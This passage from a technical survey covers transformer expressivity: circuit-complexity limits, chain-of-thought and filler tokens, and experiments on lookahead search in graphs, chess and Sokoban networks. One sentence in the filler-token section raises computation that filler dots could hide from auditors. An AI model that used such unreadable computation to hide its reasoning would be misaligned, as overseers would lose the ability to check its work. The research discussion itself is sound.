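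The models trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. One group varied in depth, from 6 to 24 layers, with vectors of 512 numbers. The other varied in width, with vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers and 6 layers. For each combination of depth and width, Merrill and Sabharwal took the best of several training runs and found the furthest position at which the model was at least 95 percent accurate.

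Each doubling of that distance took 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical figure. According to the fitted curve, increasing the depth from 6 layers to 24 extended the distance from about 23 rearrangements to about 310. Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 extended it only from 23 to 30. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of several hundred trillion numbers to match the 24-layer one.

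Merrill and Sabharwal point out that logarithmic depth is also not enough for P-complete problems, unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve in time proportional to some power of log n. Markov decision processes are among the P-complete problems. It can be hard to tell whether a problem is in NC. An example is bipartite matching, which means pairing the members of two groups so that everyone gets an acceptable partner. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that five researchers proved in June 2026 that this problem is in NC. The question had been open since the 1980s, though the answer was not a great surprise because randomised parallel methods already existed.

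### How much the theorems tell us about real models

All these limits are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without end. A real model has a maximum input length, and even a shallow circuit, if large enough, can store the answer for every input up to that length in a table. The theorems therefore do not prove that any particular model will fail at any particular task.

Asymptotic results can apply only to problems far larger than any that arise in practice. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis is faster than exhaustive search on sufficiently large problems. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that below 2^131071 variables and clauses it is an exhaustive search, and no computer could store a larger problem. Impossibility theorems can have the same limitation. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that a suitable 80-layer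 transformer could solve shuffling tasks like theirs for sequences of up to 440,000 tokens, so constant depth might never be a practical obstacle for this kind of problem.

Depth matters more for problems where doubling does not work. The largest models have roughly a hundred layers. If such a model solved a Markov decision process by working backwards, and each step took one layer, it could look at most about a hundred steps ahead in one pass. For finding a route through a known map, with no chance involved, the connectivity formula would allow paths of about two trillion steps, though the model would run out of tokens long before that. Some decision problems may have shortcuts, but as a rough guide, a single pass has room for much longer plans when outcomes are certain than when they depend on chance.

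The theorems also concern the worst case. A transformer that gave the wrong answer for just one graph of each size would not count as solving connectivity, even though it would plan very well in practice. Many real plans are short, and many graphs have several routes to the goal, so a model that finds only short paths might rarely make a mistake.

On the other hand, a model may fall far short of what its depth allows. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC0, so the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed at them when it had to answer directly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist, and a model's layers also have to interpret the text and recall facts. In the shuffling experiment, training did find a method almost as efficient as the theoretical one, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the models practised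 a single task 100 million times and received the correct state after every move. Ordinary text rarely gives the state after every step, so a language model gets much less help in learning such a method.

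## How much computing power do generated tokens add?

Each generated token gives a transformer another pass through its layers, which lets it do more serial steps. How much computing power this adds depends on what the model writes and on how fast the number of tokens may grow with the length of the input. With enough useful tokens, a model of fixed depth can run any efficient algorithm, including those for planning when outcomes are uncertain.

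### Eight swaps on a bookshelf

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps the books in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, and so on through a list of eight swaps. A model has to give the final order.

The model can answer in one pass by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, as in the cup-shuffling task. We can describe each combination by the order it would produce from ABCDE. For the list in the table below, the first round turns the eight swaps into four rearrangements, BCADE, DBEAC, AEDCB and EDCBA. The second round combines these into DCEBA and BCDEA. The third applies BCDEA to DCEBA, which means taking its second, third, fourth, fifth and first books, and gets CEBAD. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each round takes four layers and the rest of the work takes five, so a 28-layer model has room for five rounds, enough for at most 32 swaps.

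If the model may write, it can note the order after each swap.

| Places swapped | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order afterwards | BACDE | BCADE | BCEDA | DCEBA | DAEBC | DABEC | CABED | CEBAD |

Each entry depends only on the one before it and on the next swap, so one pass can easily produce it. There are 120 possible orders, which take about seven bits to tell apart, so a single token could represent any one of them. The same few layers now work for a list of any length that fits in the input.

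Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained shallow transformers to find the final order of five objects after a series of rearrangements. One group of models learned from final answers alone. A second group also had the correct intermediate order as a training target at every position, but never received it as input. A third group learned to write the intermediate orders and read them back. Only the third group did the task well. Models that didn't write out the intermediate orders mostly stayed near 20 percent accuracy, the level of guessing. Because the second group had the same intermediate orders to learn from, the third group's advantage came from feeding them back as input.

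### One gate per token

Li and colleagues also prove that, by generating T tokens, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Each token is the output of one gate.

Suppose a circuit has two inputs, gate 3 reverses input 1, and gate 4 computes the AND of input 2 and gate 3. Given the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. The vector that marks each position in the text also encodes the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches those input bits, and the MLP applies the gate. The new bit then enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so a shallow transformer can evaluate a circuit of any depth.

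This proof stores the circuit in the position vectors, and each input length needs its own circuit. The proof therefore allows a separate transformer for each length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

### Simulating a computer

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that a single transformer, used for all input lengths, can simulate a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer. The machine has a small number of internal states, a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a cursor over one cell. At each step it looks up its current state and the symbol under the cursor in a fixed table, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and which way to move the cursor.

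In the simulation, each token records one machine step: the state entered, the symbol written and the move. The model never writes out the whole tape. Each pass does three things to generate the next token.

1. It finds the cursor. The cursor's position is the sum of all moves so far, and attention can average over all the earlier tokens at once. This gives the position divided by a number that depends on the length of the text. To remove the divisor, the model represents a position x by the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), rescaled to length one. Dividing every entry by the same number doesn't change the result, so the model can compare positions that it computed at different points in the text.
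2. It reads the cell. Attention compares the current position with the cursor's position at every earlier step and picks the match, with a small bonus for recent steps so that the latest one wins. The symbol written at that step is what the cell now contains. If there is no match, the cell is still blank. The input has a read-only tape of its own, and attention goes directly to the right input token.
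3. It applies the table. The last token gives the state, and the MLP looks up the state and the symbol to produce the new token.

Here is a short run on a blank tape, leaving out the states.

| Step | Cell | Symbol found | Written at step | New symbol | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | blank | – | p | right |
| 2 | 1 | blank | – | q | right |
| 3 | 2 | blank | – | r | left |
| 4 | 1 | q | 2 | s | left |
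| 5 | 0 | p | 1 | p | right |
| 6 | 1 | s | 4 | q | right |

At step 6 the cursor is over cell 1, where the machine wrote q at step 2 and s at step 4. Attention picks step 4, the later write, so the model correctly reads s. The old q is still in the text, but the simulation no longer uses it, so a text that only grows can serve as memory that the machine overwrites.

None of these operations needs more layers as the run gets longer. Attention uses the same number of layers to add up a thousand moves, or search a thousand earlier steps, as it does for ten. The table has a fixed size, so one pass of fixed depth is enough for each machine step.

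The simulation also qualifies the point that a token holds far less information than a hidden state. Each token carries only a few bits, but it records a change in the computation's state, and attention uses these records to reconstruct the part of the state that the next step needs. The text as a whole therefore serves as the recurrent state, which can be as large as the tape.

The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention divides its weight equally among the best matches, columns do not attend to themselves, and the rescaling step can apply to a chosen part of a vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens they generate.

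### From logarithmic to polynomial chains

The simulation shows that t tokens are enough for t machine steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a model generating t tokens after an input of length n can compute no more than a Turing machine can in about t² + n² steps, because each pass compares one token with all the earlier ones. Together, these results give a hierarchy of computing power based on the number of tokens generated.

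| Tokens generated | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the bookshelf, but nothing that takes much more than n² machine steps |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The 2023 paper proved only that chains of logarithmic length stay within L. In their 2025 paper on depth, Merrill and Sabharwal lowered this to TC0, crediting Li and colleagues. The proof relies on the small number of possible chains. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^(c log n) chains of c log n tokens, which is a fixed power of n. A circuit can check them all in parallel, so its depth stays constant. For each chain, it tests whether the model would have written every token after the ones before it, and it outputs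 the answer from the one chain that passes.

This result means little for real models. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. With a vocabulary of 130,000, there are about 10¹⁰² possible chains of 20 tokens, far too many for any circuit to check. But 20 extra passes through a 28-layer model allow 560 more serial steps, so short chains could help a good deal on inputs of practical size.

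A polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve every planning problem in P, including the Markov decision processes that a single pass probably can't solve in general. For example, a model that searches in the usual way can check whether a route exists through a map of one-way roads using at most a number of tokens proportional to n². But a polynomial number of tokens can't solve problems outside P. As *Reasoning about Reasoning* points out, this means the hardest problems in NP have no chains of polynomial length unless P = NP. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model a polynomial number of times is likely to be impractical.

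### Problems that need many tokens

Proving that a chain is too short to solve a problem is harder than proving that a longer one is enough, because the proof must rule out every way of solving the problem with so few tokens. Existing proofs do this for simplified transformers.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that each attention head takes information only from the position with the highest score. One problem they study is parity, which means deciding whether a string of N bits contains an even number of 1s. The obvious method is to write the parity so far after each bit, which takes N tokens. They prove that, under their assumption, the length of any chain of thought that solves parity must grow at least in proportion to N.

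The argument starts by fixing some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each activation value then depends on only a few of the remaining free bits. Fixing those few determines the first token of the chain, fixing a few more determines the second, and so on. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines the entire chain and the answer while some bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some inputs.

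The same method shows that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to N for finding the median of N numbers and for computing the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers. For reachability in a graph, the length must grow with the number of edges times the number of bits in a vertex's name. These results don't rely on any unproved conjecture.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* simplifies the transformer differently, by limiting how much information can pass from an earlier part of the text to a later part while the model produces one token. In this setting, reachability again needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of edges, and majority needs a number proportional to the number of votes. Parity needs no chain of thought, because one bit can summarize everything earlier, so the two approaches disagree about parity. A real attention head, however, can decide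 a majority in one pass by averaging over all positions. The bounds depend as much on the chosen simplification as on the problem, although the agreement on reachability is some reason to take that bound seriously.

Tests on real models fit the general pattern. *Reasoning about Reasoning* reports that the number of tokens GPT-5.2 used on its three problems grew roughly in line with the size of the input, and that reasoning models failed when given small token budgets. It also describes a problem that needs fewer tokens, in which each item in a list points to exactly one other. Under the paper's assumptions, a model cannot follow a long series of pointers in a single step, but the number of tokens it needs depends on the length of the series rather than the size of the list. A planner should therefore need far fewer tokens to follow a known route than to find out whether any route exists.

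### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can have a model write many short chains of thought in parallel and take a majority vote on the answer, instead of having it write one long chain. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches on a graph made of two separate but identical parts. The model gets a starting vertex and two possible destinations, and must say which destination is connected to the start.

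A single chain of polynomial length always finds the answer, but if TC0 does not contain all of L, voting over a polynomial number of constant-length chains does hardly better than tossing a coin. The short chains run in parallel and counting their votes takes constant depth, so the procedure is still a shallow circuit.

Mirtaheri and colleagues find a much larger, exponential gap in a simplified model of reasoning, where each step of the chain reveals the neighbours of one vertex already found. One example is a row of d junctions with two paths from each to the next, one of length l and the other of length 2l. Nothing at the junction shows which path is shorter, so a chain that guesses takes 1.5l steps on average to reach the next junction. A chain limited to clearly fewer than 1.5ld steps needs many lucky guesses to finish, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as d grows. A vote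 among such short chains therefore needs exponentially many of them, while a single chain allowed slightly more than 2ld steps almost always succeeds. Making a chain about a third longer can thus help more than adding a very large number of short chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that real transformers follow the simplified model.

Their experiments support it, however. They trained four-layer transformers on similar graphs that also had dead ends. With five junctions, a model trained to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, found a route every time. A model trained on direct routes succeeded on 11 percent of the graphs, and one trained on the shortest routes succeeded on none. The shortest-route model apparently picked a branch at random at each junction, which would lead it along the shortest route once in 768 attempts. The full-search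 model backtracked within a single string, so it is a counterexample to LeCun's remark that a language model can search only by generating many strings and picking the best.

Mirtaheri and colleagues saw the same pattern in three openly released models with 32 billion parameters. The models needed about a thousand tokens of reasoning before they did better than chance, and voting among several chains helped only beyond that point.

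### Filler tokens

Long chains are slow because the model must generate each token before it can start on the next. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, would avoid this delay. They are fixed in advance, so the program can process all their columns in parallel. But, like extra width, they add no serial steps. This remains true if the model generates the dots itself, one per pass, because a token that is always a dot carries no information to the next pass.

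The extra columns can still be useful as workspace. A model could check whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero by using a million filler tokens, one for each way to pick three numbers in order. Each token's column fetches and adds its three numbers, and a later column checks whether any sum is zero. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) generalises this idea. Fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial number of blank padding tokens cannot go beyond TC0, and the paper proves that they can solve every problem within it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the match with circuit classes hardly depends on the type of attention or the width of the model. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a model can go beyond TC0 by running its layers repeatedly, which adds the serial depth that padding lacks.

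Early experiments with filler tokens gave mixed results. Li and colleagues report that when Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, they also had a model write only dots before its answer, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Two years later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler can help somewhat. Amiri and colleagues note that this raised the possibility of computation that nobody could audit, since the dots don't show what the model computed. According to the theory, that concern applies only to work a model can do in parallel. Even a lot of filler may not help with parity. If attention is limited to single positions, a chain made only of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of N, while a chain of written steps needs only N tokens.

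*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer's chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on what the chain said, its accuracy can be no higher than the best a shallow circuit can achieve on the task, however the transformer was trained. One of the paper's tasks is to find the result of applying a list of rearrangements to five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as is usually assumed, a shallow circuit can do no better than guess on long random lists. Small transformers trained to write the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. With filler in place of the chain, their accuracy was between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing among the 60 possible answers.

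He and colleagues then described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object. With filler, no model scored above 3 percent at any length, and they scored no higher with no chain at all. These models had learned to write real reasoning and received filler only during testing, so the result does not rule out gains for a model trained to use filler. The proof rules out such gains only on problems that need serial steps.

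### What training finds

These constructions all show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this does not mean transformers can learn to use their intermediate steps effectively, and experiments show mismatches in both directions between what transformers can compute in theory and what they learn to compute.

Trained models sometimes need a chain of thought for problems that a transformer could in theory solve without one. Parity is in TC0, and some idealised transformers can compute it in one pass, but trained transformers keep failing on long strings unless they write intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the problem's sensitivity. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so the weights have to be very precise, and training rarely finds such weights. A chain of thought replaces the problem with many small steps that each depend on a few tokens.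 A model's improvement with chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the task required more serial depth.

In other cases a model fails with a chain that should be long enough. He and colleagues trained transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements while writing only every second running product, or every third, and so on. When training supplied the correct result at every position, their four-layer models could track about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so combining two at a time should have been easy. But the models did no better than guessing unless the chain had one step for every rearrangement. Shorter chains were enough for parity, where Amiri and colleagues' models still succeeded when they wrote only about every third step.

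General-purpose models can also make poor use of the text they write. In the rotation task, the prompt listed the result of each rotation from every orientation, so a model could work through a list of eight rotations with eight look-ups. With no limit on the length of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 62 percent right with four rotations but only 29 percent with eight.

Reinforcement learning can narrow this gap. Mirtaheri and colleagues had the model they had trained on direct routes attempt new graphs, then trained it further on its successful attempts. Some of those attempts included a wrong turn and a recovery, which were absent from its original training examples. On graphs with three junctions, its success rate rose from 21 to 92 percent after four rounds, and its chains grew longer with each round.

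## How many steps ahead can a model search within one pass?

In theory, a model with a few dozen layers could search many steps ahead in one pass, because parallel doubling needs only a few more layers each time the path doubles in length. To study whether training ever produces such a search, researchers have mainly used a puzzle in which the only clue to the right move is at the far end of the path.

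### A star with identical branches

The puzzle is a graph with one central vertex and several branches of equal length:

```
        17 --- 4 --- 29
       /
      8 --- 31 --- 12 --- 6
       \
        22 --- 3 --- 15
```

The model doesn't see the drawing. It gets the edges as pairs of numbers in random order, then the start and the goal:

12 6, 8 22, 4 29, 8 31, 3 15, 17 4, 8 17, 22 3, 31 12; start 8, goal 15

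The model has to name the first vertex on the way from the start, 8, to the goal, 15. The answer is 22, but the model can't tell this from the vertices next to the start, because 17, 31 and 22 each have two edges and begin branches of the same length. The vertex numbers and the order of the edges change at random from graph to graph, so they don't help either. Only the edges 22–3 and 3–15 connect 22 to the goal, so *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes this single token as requiring lookahead along the whole branch.

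The easiest method is to work backwards. The goal, 15, shares an edge with 3, 3 shares one with 22, and 22 shares one with the start. A forward search has to follow all the branches at once or try them one after another. If there are k branches, a model that picks a neighbour of the start at random will be right 1/k of the time, so accuracy reliably above 1/k is evidence of a search.

Token feedback does not help a model that has to write the path from start to goal straight away, because its first token commits it to a branch before it has written any tokens it could use as working notes.

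### How a model learns a shortcut instead of a plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the task and trained models to write the whole path. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent design. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape until it made no errors on them. On new graphs of the same shape, all three did about as well as random guessing. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), they failed even on graphs with only two branches of five vertices each, counting the start.

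Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to *teacher forcing*, the standard way to train a language model. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct text up to that point, not from its own earlier output. In the example, the training text ends with the path 8, 22, 3, 15. To predict the 3 after 22, the model finds the edge "22 3" and copies the other number. It predicts the 15 the same way. Neither prediction requires the goal's location. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues.

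The shortcut fails only for the first move, because the start has several edges. Once the model has learned to copy the later vertices, only the first vertex still trains it to search. To find 22, the model has to combine several operations correctly, and getting all but one of them right usually gives no lower loss than getting them all wrong. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, training would have to find one combination out of 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

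Two experiments tested this explanation. In the first, the trained models received a random neighbour of the start as their first step. They nearly always followed that branch to its end, even if it led away from the goal, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. In the second, models were trained to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Every vertex then has only one possible successor, and even models trained from scratch learned the task.

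The last test replaced the correct path in the input with blank tokens, so there was nothing to copy. Most models then couldn't learn even the training graphs, but models trained on some of the easier shapes solved new graphs too. In the case the researchers examined, the model learned the vertices nearest the goal first and then worked backwards. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a related remedy, training a model to predict the next two tokens at once. Since the model has to produce both the middle vertex and the goal, it learns to reason backwards from the goal.

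These results indicate that the failure comes from training rather than generation. The model gets the first token wrong, before it has any output to read, so the failure can't be explained by the argument from LeCun and others that small errors build up as a model reads its own output.

### Search learned from a mixture of easy and hard graphs

Small transformers can learn to search many steps ahead if their training examples include both short and long searches. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer models to name the next vertex on a path through a directed graph of up to 41 vertices. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps one must search from the start to distinguish the right branch from the wrong ones.

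How far ahead a model could search depended heavily on its training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two, and a model trained on these was unreliable at five. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced set in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple cues were useless. After training on 883 million examples from this set, a model was nearly perfect at all 20 lookaheads. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

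They also worked out how the models searched, by changing attention weights one at a time to see which affected the answer, then tracing what information each of those moved. The column for each vertex stored a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets, so a set could double in size at each layer. This is close to parallel doubling, although the models often merged smaller sets than they could have. The models had more layers than they needed, so training put no pressure on them to merge efficiently, which may explain why the model trained on up to 12 steps stopped at 14.

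The method did not scale well in the experiments. As the graphs grew, a smaller share of training runs learned the task, and larger models did no better. When the models wrote out the search step by step, they needed fewer layers, but larger graphs were still difficult.

Depth was probably not the obstacle. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct transformers that write out a search one vertex at a time and look ahead before each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, such a model can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. These figures are guarantees for one construction, not upper limits, since Saparov and colleagues' six-layer models managed 20. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a two-layer model can learn to write out a complete search by gradient-based training, given suitably chosen examples. That proof covers search written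 out in text, with the correct moves supplied, so it doesn't show that a model would discover how to look ahead within a single pass.

All these models read the graph from their input, but a model can also learn one fixed graph during training. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that transformers store in their weights which vertices are neighbours and which goals are reachable through which vertices, and use both to choose the next step. But the models learned reachability only from paths they had seen. If one training path led from A to B and another from B to C, they did not reliably conclude that C was reachable from A. Such a model can write a correct route with little search, so its success is better evidence of recall than of lookahead.

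### A ceiling on what training discovers

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how deep a search a model can discover without seeing the intermediate steps or practising on easier problems. They used star graphs, with two changes. The model gives only the first vertex, so there are no later ones to copy. Each model also trains on branches of a single length, so it can't learn a two-step search and then extend it.

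They defined the number of steps as the length of a branch, so the drawing above is a three-step problem. They left out two-step problems because the answer there is the goal's neighbour. For each model, they began at three steps and trained separate copies on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. If at least one copy did better than chance on new graphs, they repeated the training from the original model with branches one step longer.

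Accuracies for different numbers of branches are hard to compare, since guessing is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A score of 1 means perfect accuracy, and 0 means the model did no better than random guessing. A model passes at a given depth if, for at least one number of branches, random guessing would do as well at most once in 100,000 tests. For example, on 100 test graphs with ten branches each, a model needs at least 26 correct answers, while guessing would get about ten.

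| Model | Preparation | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

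OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues switched off its reasoning and gave it examples in the prompt. Prompting with examples had never worked better than fine-tuning for the other models, so they regard seven steps as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn.

The numbers in the last column mean different things for different models. The fine-tuned models were almost always either nearly perfect or no better than chance. GPT-5.4 declined gradually, from an average skill of 0.82 at five steps to 0.63 at six, and its ceiling of seven means only that it still beat chance there. Without examples in the prompt, its official ceiling was five, which is probably too low. Its scores at six steps imply about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing. It missed the threshold because the test treats each number of branches separately.

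The fine-tuned models' ceilings also seem to have depended partly on whether a given training run happened to find the method. At five steps, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches almost perfectly but did no better than chance with two, three and ten, even though two branches should be no harder than five. GPT-4o failed with four branches and succeeded with all the other numbers.

The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which amounts to guessing a branch. Then its accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100 percent or stayed where it was while the model memorised its training graphs. With ten branches, it did not complete even the first stage. Larger models overcame that problem, so scale helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. Versions of the small transformer with 16 and 32 layers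 also failed at four steps, though eight layers are enough for 33 steps in Ma and Sojoudi's construction.

Attention patterns suggest that the successful small models worked backwards. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the last column's attention to the edges went to the branch that contains the goal. With k branches, this share is about 1/k if a model treats them all alike, as it was whenever the model failed. When the model succeeded with three or more branches, the share was well above 1/k. With four or five branches, the column's attention started at the goal in the lower layers and moved along the branch towards the start in higher ones. With two branches the attention was even, perhaps because a model can follow one branch and, if the goal isn't there, choose the other. Unlike Saparov and colleagues, Xu and colleagues did not alter the attention to check that the answer depended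 on it.

### Going further than the training allowed

A model that had learned the method could use it on longer branches than those in its training data. Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned only on five-step graphs, did better than chance on eight-step graphs. Yet the models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The paper's summary puts the limit of this generalisation at eight steps, although its detailed results imply nine for GPT-4o.

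At these greater depths, the models' wrong answers often named a vertex on the correct branch, but not the first one. Such answers made up 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently traced the correct branch back from the goal but stopped before reaching the first vertex. A score based on the first vertex alone counts these answers as wrong even though the model found the correct branch, so it can understate what the model computed within the pass.

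Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the backward path (15, 3, 22 in the drawing) before answering. All the pretrained models learned to do this within about 20 training updates, and they were almost perfect even on branches of 20 steps, the longest tested. Writing the path turns one long search into a series of single look-ups, and the training text supplies the right answer to each. The control therefore shows that the task is easy once a model has been taught the method, but not that a model free to write would have found the method by itself.

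In a further experiment, the small transformer that had learned to write the path was trained with the written steps removed one at a time. It could then solve six-step graphs with two branches without writing any steps, twice its previous depth. With three or more branches, its depth did not improve.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested models released since GPT-5.4 on star graphs, but results on other tasks suggest that the limit has risen. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 run in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately, with no reasoning tokens.

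| Accuracy in percent, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Tower of London | 37 | 70 |

Astra made no mistakes on n-hop lookup, even with ten hops. If each hop is one lookup, as the name suggests, ten hops take about as much serial work as tracing an eleven-step branch of a star graph backwards. But a lookup task specifies which chain to follow, whereas in a star graph the model has to work out that it should start from the goal. The Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player rearranges balls on pegs to match a pattern, is closer to planning, and Astra failed almost a third of those problems.

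In an informal test with 24 prompts, Subramani estimated Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some hops require little-known facts, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one question, the model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was always right when the question named Belgrade, but was right 20 percent of the time when the question described it as the national capital furthest down the longest river in Einstein's birthplace. These hops are not directly comparable with steps on a star graph, because recalling a fact is a different operation from following an edge in the prompt.

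Astra may also run its layers more than once per token. If so, its results would not show what an ordinary single pass can do.

### Networks that play games

A network can learn to look ahead without writing anything, at least in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer that suggests moves for the program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but they examined the network alone. The network has one column for each square of the board, so they could see where it stores information about a later move.

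"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that the network's choice of move depended unusually heavily on activations at the squares where later moves in the best line would take place. Some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. In positions where the network identified a single best continuation, a simple classifier could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy. These findings meet the standard for planning better than the classifier result alone would, because changing the representation of the later move affected the choice of the present one. The study shows that the network looks ahead, but it doesn't measure how many moves ahead it can look.

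The other well-known case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push may make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The network runs the same layers several times before each move and carries its state over to the next move. It solved more levels when given extra rounds of computation before its first move. In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes made pointless moves at the start of a level, and made fewer when given extra rounds beforehand. It seems to have learned to make these moves to get more computation before the moves that matter.

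*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) found that the network's activations encode its plans for where to push each box, and that altering these representations changed its later actions.

Pointless moves in Sokoban give a recurrent network more serial steps of computation because its state carries over from one move to the next. Filler tokens don't give a language model any extra serial steps. The Sokoban result is therefore evidence about recurrence, and only the chess result is evidence about what a model can do in a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

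The chess network also has advantages that a language model lacks. It only plays chess, and all its columns can attend to each other in both directions. It was also trained on moves chosen by explicit search, so its training data contained the results of lookahead for every position, from simple captures to long combinations.

### Finding a search and carrying one out

Xu and colleagues argue that the results on graphs are consistent if we distinguish between executing a search and discovering it. Saparov and colleagues' models learned to look 20 steps ahead because they could learn short searches first and then extend them. Models trained only on long branches get no useful feedback until the whole search works, and training doesn't find a search longer than a few steps by chance. The strongest support comes from Xu and colleagues' own experiments, where the same model could execute an eight-step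 search but could not learn it from eight-step graphs.

The two studies are harder to compare because Saparov and colleagues, whose edges came in random order, let every column attend to the whole input. In a language model, the column over an early edge can't attend to later ones, so it's harder to merge paths in parallel. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that Saparov and colleagues succeeded on star graphs with models that could attend both ways, and did not try star graphs with one-way models. They did train one-way models on other graphs, with positive results, so one-way attention is probably not the whole explanation.

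Training on a mixture of easy and hard examples does not always teach a model to search either. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of a four-layer model to identify which of two vertices was reachable. The training problems had three to six hops, and the test problems had seven to twelve. A version that answered directly did fairly well on the shorter problems, but it relied heavily on how many edges pointed to each candidate, which happened to correlate with the right answer. Its accuracy changed sharply when the researchers reversed this cue. Because this shortcut was available, the model did not learn to search, even though its training included short problems.

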